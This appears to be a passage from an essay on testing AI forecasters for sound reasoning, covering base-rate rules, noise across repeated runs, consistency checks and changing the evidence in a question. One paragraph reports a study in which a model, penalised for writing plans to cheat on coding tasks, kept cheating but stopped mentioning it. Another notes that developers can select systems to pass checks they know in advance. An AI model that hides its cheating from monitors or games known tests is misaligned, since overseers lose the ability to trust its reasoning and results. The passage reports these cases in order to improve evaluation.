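Judging explanations creates a new opportunity for selection. Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one whose explanations reviewers rate highest. The ratings depend on how sound the reasoning is and how well it reads. If these contribute equally and independently to the differences in ratings, only half of the chosen prompt's lead should come from better reasoning. The other half should come from style, and unlike a lead due to luck, it will persist on new questions because reviewers will still like the style.

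Training that rewards or penalises a model's explanations can make them less reliable. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it. If a developer penalises a forecasting model for writing that it copied a market price, the model might likewise keep copying prices but stop mentioning it.

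Good writing style helps a system less when a tester changes the evidence and looks only at the probabilities. Developers can still select for passing these tests if they know them in advance, as Paleka and colleagues' adjusted system shows. Testers should therefore write new checks and keep them hidden from developers.

### When a base rate is enough

Some forecasts deserve trust even though hardly any reasoning went into them. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Louis Wang (2026) tested a simple rule on questions about data series, such as whether an economic figure will be higher in three months. The rule counts how often the series rose over past periods of the same length and adjusts the result slightly. When there is too little history, it uses the prior supplied with the question.

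On sixteen sets of ForecastBench questions from 2025, the rule had an average Brier score of 0.1841. A more elaborate system, which chose between the rule and other methods for each question, scored 0.1839. An imitation of a multi-agent forecaster scored 0.2054. Wang concludes that more reasoning isn't always better. But the systems he compared were fixed programs that imitate the structure of language-model agents, so the result doesn't show that the rule would beat a real agent.

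The rule still counts as sound reasoning because its steps also work on other questions and anyone can check them. A tester should ask whether the past cases resemble the present one and how well the rule does on this type of question. It scored 0.111 on conflict data from one of the sets, but 0.251 on share prices, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%.

A base rate is least reliable when something has changed the process behind it. The experts who reviewed Opus's forecasts listed relying on base rates in such cases as a common error, and the Brazilian bill is an example. The bill's history of missed votes justified a low forecast until Brazil was about to host a climate summit. A forecaster that reasons well should be able to state what fact would make it abandon the base rate, and a tester can then supply that fact and see whether it does.

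### Tests that anyone can run

A customer can run several of these tests through an ordinary website or app. She should turn off the system's memory and use a new session for each question, so that it can't match its earlier answers.

She first needs to know how much the forecast varies by chance. When Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, the standard deviation was about 8 percentage points, and on 38% of the questions it gave forecasts on both sides of 50%. With that much noise, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 5 points, so a change of less than 10 points may be due to chance. Forecasts near 0% or 100% usually vary less. Five runs of the colds forecast would cost $40.

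The customer can then ask related questions. Suppose the system gives a 7% chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. In other sessions, it gives a 30% chance that a preventive spray will win approval by 2033, and a 40% chance that the rate will halve by 2040 if the spray is approved by then. The last two numbers imply a chance of at least 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, so the three can't all be right. She doesn't know which one is wrong, but she has a good reason not to rely on the 7%.

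The most direct way to test whether an AI forecaster uses the evidence is to change the evidence. An evaluator can add one sentence to the question, such as "Assume that the main trial of the spray fails next year", and write down beforehand which way the forecast should move. She should also try the opposite assumption, that the trial succeeds. The original forecast has to lie between the two new forecasts, so if both are higher, the system is reacting to the mention of a trial and not to its result. An irrelevant change, such as listing the background facts in a different order, should not move the forecast by more than the usual noise.

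A few other checks take an hour or less:

- Open ten of the sources and see whether they support the claims in the explanation. There may be hundreds, so it is best to pick those behind the main points and a few at random.
- Ask for the probability alone, without an explanation. If the answer is the same, the explanation may be only a summary of a forecast the system had already made, so she should give more weight to the tests that change the evidence.
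- Paste the system's evidence into a different model with search turned off. If the two forecasts differ widely, find out which fact they weigh differently.
- Ask for the strongest reason why the forecast might be wrong, then ask in a new session for a forecast that takes this reason into account. A large change suggests that the original forecast overlooked it.

Someone with programming skills can do this on a larger scale. FutureSearch has published the Bench to the Future 2 questions with enough research to forecast them offline, and has since released a third version with 2,386 questions. A tester can delete one passage from the research for each question and measure how far the forecast moves. The model's training must have ended before the events, because a model trained on the outcome may give the same forecast whatever the tester deletes. Liptay and colleagues suspected that Claude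 Opus 4.7 was already drawing on outcomes in its training data for the questions from 2025.
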